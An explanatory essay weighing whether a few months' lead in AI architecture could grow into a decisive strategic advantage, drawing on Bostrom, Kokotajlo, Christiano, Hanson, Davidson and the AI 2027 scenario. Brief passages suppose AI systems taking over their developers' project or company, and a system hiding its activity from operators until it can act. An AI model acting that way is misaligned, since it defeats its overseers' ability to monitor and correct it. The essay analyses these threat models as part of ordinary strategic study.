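# Could a lead of a few months in AI architecture grow into a decisive strategic advantage?

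## What the question is and which steps the answer depends on

Companies and states compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and at most times one of them is somewhat ahead. Researchers have disagreed for nearly two decades about what such a lead could become once AI systems do most AI research. Some think it could widen until the leader could dominate every rival. Others expect rivals to catch up, as they usually have with other technologies.

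Suppose a company discovers a new design for its AI models that gives the same results as the old one with a tenth of the computation. The company keeps the design secret. Its closest rival owns just as many chips and will need perhaps six months to find something as good.

The models here are neural networks: very large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A network's architecture is its design, meaning how its parts connect and what each part computes. The data, the size of the network and the procedure for adjusting the numbers are separate matters. Training a network takes an enormous count of simple arithmetic operations, and that count is the training compute. Since a better architecture gets more out of each operation, researchers multiply computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to a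 fixed baseline, and call the product effective compute. The company in the example has bought no new chips, yet its effective compute for training has gone up tenfold. It can train the old model for a tenth of the cost, or spend the old budget on a model that would cost its rival ten times as much. (The finished model need not be any cheaper to run, which matters if the company wants to run a great many copies.)

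*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a plain-language account of Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, reports his estimate of the gap in effective compute between an AI that could do 20% of human jobs and one that could do all of them. The estimate runs from one to nine factors of ten, with the most probability near four, and rests on admittedly hand-wavy considerations. The new architecture's factor of ten would cover the whole gap at the low end of that range and about a quarter of it near the middle.

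So far this is an ordinary commercial advantage. Automated AI research would change that. AI systems would do the work of AI researchers and engineers, from proposing ideas to writing code and running experiments, with little or no human help. If the company's better model is also better at AI research, the company can use it to find the next improvement.

### Three ways to measure a lead

"Six months ahead" only partly describes the company's position, because a lead can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. The leader is the developer or country in front, and the follower is its best-placed rival. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment, usually expressed as a ratio.

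One can also count the ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) builds a toy model on this count, where "soft takeoff" means a gradual transition to very powerful AI. Each project in the model innovates at its own rate, either publishes or hoards its innovations, and can use everything public plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead of every other, even though the others together innovate faster.

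A follower can get closer to the leader in time and in the number of ideas it is missing, yet fall much further behind in capability. Suppose that AI systems double in capability every year and the follower is a year behind. The leader's systems are then twice as good, and the difference consists of twenty unpublished tricks worth about 3.5% each. Later, AI systems do most of the research, and capability doubles every month. The follower has meanwhile copied the old tricks and cut its delay to four months. Capability now doubles four times in those four months, so the leader's systems are sixteen times as good as the follower's, and the difference might consist of only four ideas that each double capability.

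The opposite can happen when progress slows. If the doubling time stretches from one year to two and the follower stays a year behind, the gap falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.4. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests that competitors may narrow the gap with a leader that runs into diminishing returns.

Kokotajlo's scenario follows the first pattern. The leading project starts a year ahead, and some mixture of spying, sales and leaks narrows the lead to six months, but by then six months are worth far more. Borrowing a slogan from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he assumes that progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He equates the six months with 15 to 150 years of progress in that era, but his multiplier gives 5 to 50 years. The error doesn't change the direction of the argument,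 but the size of the lead matters for what comes next.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the fifth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of that chapter, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A company that captured the entire market for AI would not meet this definition, and neither would a state that could defeat its strongest rival but not a coalition.

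Kokotajlo estimates roughly how large a lead would have to be by applying the Elo rating from chess to the ability of states to make war. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about nine times in ten. Kokotajlo claims, while noting that he is no historian, that on several occasions in the last 300 years the most powerful state stood at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. He therefore uses thirty years of Industrial Revolution progress as his approximate threshold. A six-month lead reaches it only if progress is about sixty times as fast as it was then, and falls well short if progress is ten times as fast. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the key arguments of his 2019 essay had an important flaw, and he proposed an improved version.

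If an actor fully used such an advantage, the result would be a unipolar outcome, in which that actor holds power that no rival or coalition can check. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a broader concept, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced, so a singleton need not be a tyranny.

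An actor that could dominate the world might not try to. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attempt world conquest. Bostrom names several things that hold human groups back, including confusion about the consequences and the difficulty of coordinating the people involved. In Grace's summary, he concludes that a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to try to take over. Kokotajlo similarly worries that an AI system that does not share its developers' aims might take over from inside the leading project. A project that did control its AI might hold back and, for instance, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

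A company and a state would also need different things to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a guest section of Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same crude arithmetic, a state that already produced a fifth of the world's output would need only a fourfold increase to equal everyone else combined. Output is not the same as power, and one reader objected that a project need only overcome the world's armies, not its whole economy. But states already have armies, and Christiano replied that an economically dominant firm would more probably have its assets confiscated by force than succeed in seizing those of others.

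The company may nonetheless be the one with the architecture. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought a single corporation or small group was more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similarly large advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. Computing power goes to those who already have wealth, and governments can control it to some extent. Breakthroughs come in larger jumps and depend more on luck. The answer also depends on how long someone controls the system. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* considers a rogue employee who controls a superintelligent system for a few hours and a military coup that holds one for a few days. Cyberweapons would require only a computer, but nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which an employee could not gather in a few hours.

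### The chain of steps

For the company with the secret architecture to end up with a decisive strategic advantage, five things have to hold.

1. The architecture gives a real lead. The tenfold saving has to hold for the largest models and on the tasks that matter, not only in the tests where the company first saw it. The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, wrote in a passage that Grace quotes that he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable choices. His experience ended some twenty years before he wrote that, long before today's neural networks, so it is weak evidence about them. Grace also understood him to mean by "architectural" any innovation with a large effect, which is wider than the sense here.

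2. AI systems automate research while the lead lasts. If the lead lasts six months and automation is three years away, the follower draws level long before it matters, and the two start the decisive stretch together.

3. The gap then widens faster than rivals copy. Bostrom notes that copying and implementing an idea takes time even when its originator publishes it freely. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying will not speed up 10 to 100 times merely because research does, since humans in ordinary institutions will still be doing the leaking. He says he is not confident of this, and new AI tools could make spying easier or harder. The leader also has to hoard the technology. Christiano observes that small groups usually sell or lease what they invent, because its usefulness grows with the scale of its deployment.

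4. The gap converts into economic or military power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the default route for a national project: automate AI development, then automate the development of other technologies that would give the advantage. AI workers that replace human ones might instead bring a large economic advantage without any further rise in capability. Whether cyber attacks would be enough, or persuasion and propaganda without any attack at all, the same work leaves as open questions. Conversion can be slow. Wu points out that chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. It can also fail because the capability has many owners. If the company sells its AI to thousands of customers, Grace notes, the copies may together outperform humanity while acting for much of society and not for the company.

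5. Nobody stops it. Rivals do not need to match the leader, only to acquire enough to resist. Wu claims that countervailing power usually takes less time to build than dominance, though the dissertation offers little evidence for that. A coalition could also pool its research. Kokotajlo doubts that coalitions would manage this, because AI progress comes from rare, gifted individuals talking face to face. That reason loses much of its force once AI systems do the research, which is the very situation in dispute.

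The argument fails if any one of the five steps fails. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that all the earlier ones held, the chance that all five held would be about 17%. These figures are only an illustration. The probabilities are conditional because the steps are related. Very rapid progress would make several of them more likely at once, by widening the gap, shortening the time for conversion and leaving opponents less time to organise. The five steps do not cover every route to dominance, since a leader could also get there with an ordinary architecture and more chips or more money.

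### Where the dispute comes from

The argument took shape in late 2008, when Hanson and the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* recounts. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). By fast he meant weeks or hours, and he had in mind an AI that could quickly deliver technical advances that would take humans decades. Bostrom's book supplied much of the vocabulary now used to describe a single project pulling ahead, and allowed that a leader might win even if a second project had already begun its own fast increase in capability. Christiano became the best-known source of the objection that progress would be gradual and spread over many projects. On that view, ordinary political and economic competition decides the outcome more than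 any one agent does, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs why gradual progress would prevent a single winner. The runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back with some effect and would soon reach the leader's present level, even if the leader had moved on by then. The same page also raises the possibility that progress is gradual up to some threshold of general ability and very fast after it, which doesn't fit neatly with either view.

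## The case that a short lead would grow

People who think a lead of months could become decisive are mostly thinking about speed. Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) "takeoff". He asked whether the frontrunner would complete it before anyone else came close. A reader's notes on his chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), describe how an AI that became strongly superintelligent some months before any other might have time to deal with its potential rivals and establish a singleton.

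In the discussion under Grace's summary, even Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He also described how a small company might become dominant without growing large first. If AI research capacity abruptly went from a minor share of the world's resources to most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. He thought this was not too likely, and less likely still if people communicated clearly about what was coming.

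On this version everything depends on sudden change, which critics think improbable. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay tried to do without it.

### The argument from proportion

Kokotajlo grants his opponents' prediction that many projects will share in continuous progress at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution. He argues that even so, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

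He supports his thirty-year threshold for dominance with the example of iron-hulled steamships, which made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He suggests that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer side would be limited only by its ammunition. Any of the Great Powers of 1910 could have taken Africa, Asia and South America if the other powers had not resisted. He argues that nobody dominated the world because several countries were always close together at the technological frontier.

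If progress runs *s* times as fast as it did then, thirty years' worth of it takes 30/*s* years.

| Speed relative to the Industrial Revolution | Lead equal to 30 industrial years | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years |
| 30 times | 1 year | 15 years |
| 60 times | 6 months | 30 years |
| 100 times | under 4 months | 50 years |

This arithmetic gives the size of the lead someone would need, but it doesn't show that anyone would get it. Nobody did in the industrial age. Suppose a follower in that era was two years behind. If progress and copying both became 100 times faster, the delay would shrink to about a week, and that week would be worth two years of industrial progress, so the leader's advantage would be the same as before. If progress sped up but the delay stayed at two years, the lead would be worth two hundred years of industrial progress.

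So the argument depends mainly on the premise that the follower's delay, counted in ordinary months, shrinks much less than progress speeds up. Kokotajlo's main support for it is that people leak and spy at a human pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He adds that selling a technology makes it easier to copy, but AI companies can go for years without a profit. He noted in 2019 that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. A leading project might live on investors' or government money for five years or so and keep its best work to itself.

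He raises the historical objection that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad anyway. He answers that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project does.

Kokotajlo points out that the hoarding model from the same essay leaves out the intelligence explosion, because it keeps each project's rate of innovation fixed. If a project innovates faster the more innovations it can use, the project with the larger hoard also grows faster, and the gap widens quickly. When he corrected the essay, he kept the proportion between speed and the lead required, and it recurs throughout his later work.

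### From years to months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, making as much military progress in less than a decade as humans made in the twentieth century. At that rate, at least ten times the historical one, the lead of one to three years he describes would be equal to at least 10 to 30 years of ordinary progress. He compares this to the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He also expects an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots, so that the leader would out-produce everyone else too.

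Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only a few months could plausibly be decisive. If the takeoff is rapid, that could be the gap between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. Those first superhuman systems might give the leader a decisive advantage even before they were widely deployed, for instance by hacking older militaries and shutting them down. The leader would then not need years to re-equip its forces. He is much more confident that a lead of a couple of years would be decisive, but concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

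He expected that within a few years, Western companies' better algorithms would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. The tenfold saving from the company's secret architecture is at the bottom of that range. But he expected this advantage to last only if the companies kept their secrets, and he thought their security in 2024 was so weak that stealing them would be trivial for China.

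### The lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, turns the argument into a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its competitors by three to nine months. The best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

AI 2027 uses a multiplier to track how much AI speeds up the leader's algorithmic research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI achieves what would take a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. The scenario assumes that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and that computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, so overall progress in June is about 5 times as fast as usual.

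In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the weights of an OpenBrain model (the adjusted numbers that make up a trained network) in February 2027. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, but those two months represent more research than a six-month gap did in early 2026. At the research speed of early 2026, six months equalled about nine months of ordinary algorithmic research. In the two months up to August 2027, OpenBrain's research speed rises from 10 to 25 times the ordinary rate, so the gap equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. DeepCent's own multiplier in August is 10. If both multipliers stayed constant, OpenBrain's lead would grow by another fifteen months of ordinary research every month.

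In AI 2027, OpenBrain's automated researchers develop a new architecture in March 2027. It lets a model pass its internal state back to its own early layers, so the model no longer has to write its thoughts down as text. AI 2027 estimates that this could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as text. Together with a better training method, the architecture produces a model that codes better than any human, yet OpenBrain's multiplier only reaches 4 because experiments still need computing power. A spy then passes the new model's design to China, but DeepCent still falls behind, mainly because it has half as much computing power. So even in this fast scenario, OpenBrain keeps its lead through automated research and the chips to run it, rather than by keeping the architecture secret.

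In the *AI 2027* scenario, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack. The summary on the scenario's site goes further, claiming that an individual or small group with total control over superintelligent systems could seize total power, and a small committee in the story is in a position to try.

### What six months would be worth

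Later in 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about whether a country could use a lead like this to outgrow the world, meaning to produce more than everyone else combined without first conquering anyone. Davidson was more doubtful, so his estimate of the gap is useful.

Davidson assumed a software intelligence explosion at the pace of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems improve the algorithms, the better algorithms make better AI systems, and progress accelerates without a matching increase in hardware. A six-month lead would then amount to about a millionfold advantage in effective compute. He translated this into perhaps 1,000 times more researchers who think four times faster and are also much smarter, by perhaps twice the difference between a median expert and a top one. The greater number and speed account for a factor of 4,000, so on a simple reading the remaining factor of 250 goes into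 the quality of the thinking. He considered this gap much bigger than any the United States had over China in the last 70 years.

A millionfold gain in six months is a tenfold gain every month, or a doubling about every nine days. At that pace, the tenfold saving from the secret architecture equals one month of progress. The architecture's efficiency would matter less than whether it let the company start the explosion first.

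Kokotajlo converted the same six-month lead into years of military progress. If everything runs 100 times faster than normal, six months equals a 50-year lead in military technology. He said that over the last century or so, a 20-year lead, or 40 for anyone who thinks 20 is too few, would arguably have let a small country beat a large one.

He used Israel as his example of a small country. He first gave it 5% of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, but immediately dropped that version because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with so many more chips. In the version he kept, which he called unlikely, Israel gets superintelligence six months before the United States. Israel converts existing factories to make cheap, effective robots. It sells software, drugs, video games and consulting abroad and spends the income on minerals and other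 materials. Within months it is close to covering its desert with fusion reactors and strip mines, or whatever else the new economy runs on. By the time the United States converts its first factories, Israel has very advanced ones mass-producing robots and weapons.

Kokotajlo thought that the leader in such a case could hold more than half of the world's production, weighted by its usefulness for further growth, before the follower's AI was nearly as good. If the rest of the world's capital stayed constant, a country with a quarter of the world's productive capital would have to triple its own capital to own half, which takes about one and a half doublings. A country with half a percent would have to multiply its capital about 200 times. To do that in six months, it would have to double its capital every three or four weeks, though it could also buy capital abroad with its earnings.

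Davidson agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it gained more than half of the world's physical capital within six months of the software explosion running out. He was less sure that physical capital would double even every three months that early on. Kokotajlo called the industrial part of *AI 2027* an extremely unconfident best guess. He also gave a probability between 5% and 50% to a much faster scenario, in which superintelligent systems would design microscopic machines, run a minimum of experiments in thousands of rented laboratories and have the machines working in under three months. Davidson accepted that the probability of this scenario was above 5%.

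Kokotajlo attached four conditions to the claim about small countries. The takeoff has to be about as fast as in *AI 2027*. The head start has to be sizeable, and he wrote that years would definitely be enough and months might be. The leader has to avoid physical attack and any very strong embargo or blockade, although he suspected that a blockade might fail if the leader needed few outside materials to start its robot economy. At some point the leader also has to turn its economic advantage into control of territory, or expand into space, because otherwise the others will eventually catch up.

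He expected the Israeli government and the company to cooperate closely, but didn't think this was essential. A company might outgrow the world by itself if it sold ordinary products and used the cash to build industrial technology that it never sold.

### Slowing the rivals down

The arguments so far consider only how the leader could progress faster. Several of these writers add that it would also use its lead to slow its rivals down, in which case an initial lead of six months could grow.

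Politics is the mildest way a short lead could grow. In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies realize in July 2027 that they can no longer compete, and they push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain. They are too late because OpenBrain already has the President's support. The government instead tightens its restrictions on chip exports to China, which makes DeepCent more likely to fall further behind.

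The leader could also absorb its rivals' computing power. In the scenario, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over private industry, to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power would rise from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent would have 10%. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times more computing power makes AI research about three times faster. If so, the added data centres would make OpenBrain's research only about 50% faster, but the companies that lost them would drop out of the race.

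Sabotage is the most aggressive way to widen a lead. In *AI 2027*, the United States responds to the theft of an American model by launching cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a hardened site cut off from outside networks. The Pentagon later plans missile strikes on Chinese data centres. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo described similar options for a real American government, ranging from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and physical strikes. He recommends none of these, and favours a verified agreement between the United States and China to proceed slowly.

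Davidson thought sabotage was probably the strongest argument on Kokotajlo's side. A leader with a six-month lead has to bargain with firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML can refuse a poor offer, wait six months and deal with the follower. But if the leader can use sabotage to keep everyone else from superintelligence for years, ASML loses that option. Kokotajlo doubted that ASML could hold out in either case, since the leader could hack it, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides.

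The follower can foresee all this too. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, considers what China might do if the United States were going to reach superintelligence three months earlier. China might accept defeat, or it might do something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. He hopes that if both sides foresaw this, it could lead to a deal. The argument that a lead would grow assumes that the follower doesn't attack, and that assumption is least secure just when the lead is about to become decisive.

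### How the scenario has held up

*AI 2027* was never presented as its authors' middle estimate. Kokotajlo's forecast had 2027 as the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and some of his co-authors had later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

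AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2030 in late 2025 but was back at about 2028 by the time of the Lawfare interview.

The grade is weak evidence on whether a lead would grow, because it covers a year in which human researchers still did most of the work, while the argument depends on the speed of progress after AI systems take over that work. According to the scenario, the decisive stretch of 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than depicted. If progress were five times slower, Davidson's six months would bring a factor of about 16 in effective compute instead of a million.

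Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China, as they are in the scenario. One of the scenario's writers has since found the race between companies to be closer than it assumed, but still thinks a lead of a couple of months is a reasonable guess for a few years from now.

### What the argument assumes

Put together, the case for a growing lead rests on these assumptions:

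- Automated research makes progress tens of times faster, in weapons and manufacturing as well as in AI algorithms.
- Military advantage depends on how much progress separates two sides, however few months it took, and a margin that would have been decisive in the industrial age would be decisive again.
- The follower's delay shrinks much less than progress speeds up, even when the follower has capable AI of its own.
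- The leader keeps its best systems to itself and can pay its way without selling what rivals need to catch up.
- The leader has enough computing power to stay in front. Kokotajlo's first Israel example failed on this point.
- Software progress doesn't run out, and let the follower draw level, before the leader has turned it into factories, weapons or some other lasting advantage.
- Suppliers and trading partners cannot hold out for a large share of the gains.
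- Rivals do not attack or blockade the leader in time, or cannot do so effectively.

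## The case that a short lead would erode

Most people who expect a short lead to erode still expect AI to become very powerful. Kokotajlo built his case on Christiano's slogan about very fast progress. Hanson expects machines to eventually overtake humans at nearly every mental task. They doubt that one project would have such a system to itself, or that a single idea could matter so much. Other critics doubt that a system would give its owner much power while it stayed in a laboratory.

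### Slightly worse systems come first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself, so if many people want it, somebody will make the worse version first. He also claims that an AI slightly worse than an extremely intelligent one would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both claims are right, whoever builds the extremely intelligent system first will face rivals who have had something close to it for a while.

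He made this view testable by predicting that world output should double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. As he described the opposing view, growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000%, with no period of 30% growth in between.

When Christiano presented the essay to other researchers, he used a hypothetical AI to illustrate how much the surrounding world matters. This AI falls as far short of the final system as a chimpanzee falls short of a human. He thought its owner would almost certainly gain a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018. But by the time anyone could build it, other people would have AI almost as good, along with whatever wealth and weapons the earlier systems had brought them.

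The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is also the best-known objection to Christiano's argument. Their brains are very similar, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answers that AI developers constantly select for usefulness, which evolution never did with chimpanzees, so usefulness should rise more smoothly in AI than it did in apes.

Replying to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. For example, the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added rather little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. On the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, he argued that evolution could not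 have added many genes on the way to humans, so a small change in design must be able to open up many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

He also pointed to thresholds outside the AI. A system that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would wait, because they would catch it, until it was certain of hiding everything and could act.

Yudkowsky's examples show that nearly equal technology does not guarantee nearly equal results, but they don't show that this applies to AI research. Thresholds can also protect a follower as well as a leader. For example, an attack that destroys 95% of a rival's nuclear missiles may leave enough of them to deter the attacker. So far AI has developed more as Christiano expected, with several companies releasing long series of slightly better models. His own test is still unresolved, because world output has not come close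 to doubling in four years.

A simpler reply, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is that a system from six months ago is only slightly worse if progress is slow. If a leader is six months ahead and its advantage grows only as fast as world output, it leads by about 9% while output doubles every four years, and by about 41% once output doubles every year. Neither lead would be enough to dominate the world. But AI may improve much faster than the economy. Davidson estimates that at the pace of *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would amount to a factor of a million in effective compute, which would make the follower's system far worse than the leader's.

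Christiano's definition requires a gradual start but doesn't limit the speed afterwards. The simpler reply therefore succeeds if AI research accelerates far more than the rest of the economy. If the two accelerate together, the follower stays close enough to resist.

### A state could pull ahead where a company could not

Christiano accepts more of the opposing argument than his reputation suggests. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated. This closely resembles Kokotajlo's argument from proportion, and Kokotajlo was surprised to hear it from him. Kokotajlo thought a decisive strategic advantage was significantly more likely if a state was involved than if a private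 company acted alone.

They agree about states but disagree about companies, mainly because companies are much smaller. One reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 essay measured the gap in doublings. A project spending a billion dollars a year would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest of the world, and one spending a hundred billion about ten times. A large country would need only one or two doublings. An account of how a company came to dominate the world would mostly have to explain how it doubled ten or more times without governments intervening.

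In a related argument, Christiano said that a company with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a project. If instead a company with a small share of the world's computing power were unbeatable because it had more than any single rival, investors would have passed up enormous profits by not building something larger. He did not rule this out, but thought anyone who predicted such a market failure should explain it.

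Kokotajlo answered that wealth is a poor guide to who can take over. By his rough guess, Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's people and income, and he ruled the region three years later. Pizarro then did much the same in Peru. But thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped Cortés, so we can't tell from his success how much his technology mattered.

Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government from inside rather than fighting the United States. It would use lobbying and activism that AI has made far more effective, and perhaps some underhand methods. He usually also imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company.

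This is a fair answer to the arithmetic of doublings, because a company that controlled a government would not have to grow to a government's size. But the outcome would then depend on whether officials, courts and voters noticed and resisted. A six-month lead over another AI company doesn't determine that, so the company with the secret architecture would need a political advantage as well as a technical one.

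### Useful innovations are many and small

In 2014, Hanson challenged Bostrom's scenario by asking how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can.

Hanson thought most of the value of innovation comes from a very large number of small improvements, which many different people make while working on particular problems, so he did not think a brilliant design would be enough. He expected a capable mind, similarly, to be a big collection of useful parts and knowledge, and he thought its overall design would matter less than getting the many details right. During the 2008 debate he praised Cyc, a project that had spent decades entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He agreed with its founder, Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they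 knew so little.

If the secret architecture's tenfold saving comes from one idea, the company may leap ahead overnight. If a typical improvement is worth 2.5%, the company needs about 93 of them for the same saving. It will find them over months or years, while its rivals find many of the same ones and others it has missed. A large lead would then be hard to build in the first place.

Cyc turned out to be a poor example. Today's language models learned from huge amounts of text, without people typing in the facts, and one general design handles tasks that Hanson might have expected to need many separate parts. His broader point about knowledge held up better, since the same design is of little use without the data.

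Hanson's claim is about what usually happens, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Believers in a decisive insight can cite AlphaGo and human evolution here too, and nobody can rule out the kind of discovery they have in mind. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes it as an insight that turns mere pattern matchers into true intelligence, with no gradual progress in between.

A better reply is that, although improvements are small, the leader's automated researchers could find a hundred of them in the time a human team needs for one. The leader would then get its tenfold saving without any great insight. That would also answer Hanson's question about what makes one project faster than the rest of the world, but only while the rest of the world lacks automated researchers of similar quality, so Christiano's point about slightly worse systems still applies.

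Many small improvements may also be harder to copy than one large one. A rival can take a single big idea from one leaked document, but may struggle to reproduce a hundred minor adjustments to data, code and training without the people who made them. So Hanson's premise makes a sudden large lead unlikely, but a lead already built up from small improvements might be quite durable.

#### The cost of not trading

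Hanson also expected AI projects to do better by sharing and trading what they made. A project that worked alone would have to reproduce everything the others bought from one another. Christiano argued that inventors let other people use their inventions in exchange for money, which finances more inventions. A project that refused to sell would therefore fall behind in funding and then in computing power.

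Very fast economic growth makes this worse for a secretive project. Kokotajlo had argued that investors could fund one for several years, but in discussion he came to see the difficulty. If the economy is multiplying in size, the investors who can afford the leading project this year will be relatively poor three years later, unless the project itself has been earning money. The project might still have the most ideas, but it would lose its lead as its share of the world's funding shrank.

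There are two good ways around the problem. First, a company can sell the use of its technology without selling the technology itself, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies already do this when they let customers send questions to a model that stays on the company's own machines, though rivals can learn something from the answers. Second, a government could tax a booming AI economy and give the money to one secret project, whose income would then grow with the economy even if it never sold anything. This is another reason to take a state's lead more seriously than a company's.

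Kokotajlo also thought that secrecy would favour a single project over a coalition. One company can keep its ideas secret much more easily than thousands of firms that trade with each other, so the leader would have everybody's ideas plus its own. Christiano wasn't persuaded, because the same reasoning applies to any firm in any industry, and better secrecy doesn't usually make up for the business a firm loses by not trading. He also saw a tension in the argument, which assumes that spying will speed up much less than research. If so, stolen ideas should make up a smaller part of anyone's progress than they do today.

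Overall, the argument from trade has become somewhat weaker. It works well against a company that sells nothing, though much less well against one that sells access to a good model and keeps its best research system for itself.

### Invention is fast and adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which they are expanding into a book. They expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they think its effects will unfold over decades.

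*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, sets out the four stages of their framework. First, developers improve the underlying models. Then companies build products from them, such as programs that write code. Next, early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations, laws and industries change to fit the technology, which takes decades. Narayanan says this last stage has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

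His main example is the electric factory. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, changed nothing else, and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power anywhere on the floor, so owners could lay out the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, under new labour laws.

Narayanan therefore argues that no capability milestone will bring the economic gains to whoever reaches it first, which is why he rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project. If he is right, the company with the secret architecture could reach every milestone six months early and gain very little over a rival that was better at putting AI to use.

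#### What has changed since the gains of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument never depended on weak models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who came round to the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them might not have understood it. Rapid progress in capability since then doesn't refute the thesis, because the essay says the delay comes after the models are built.

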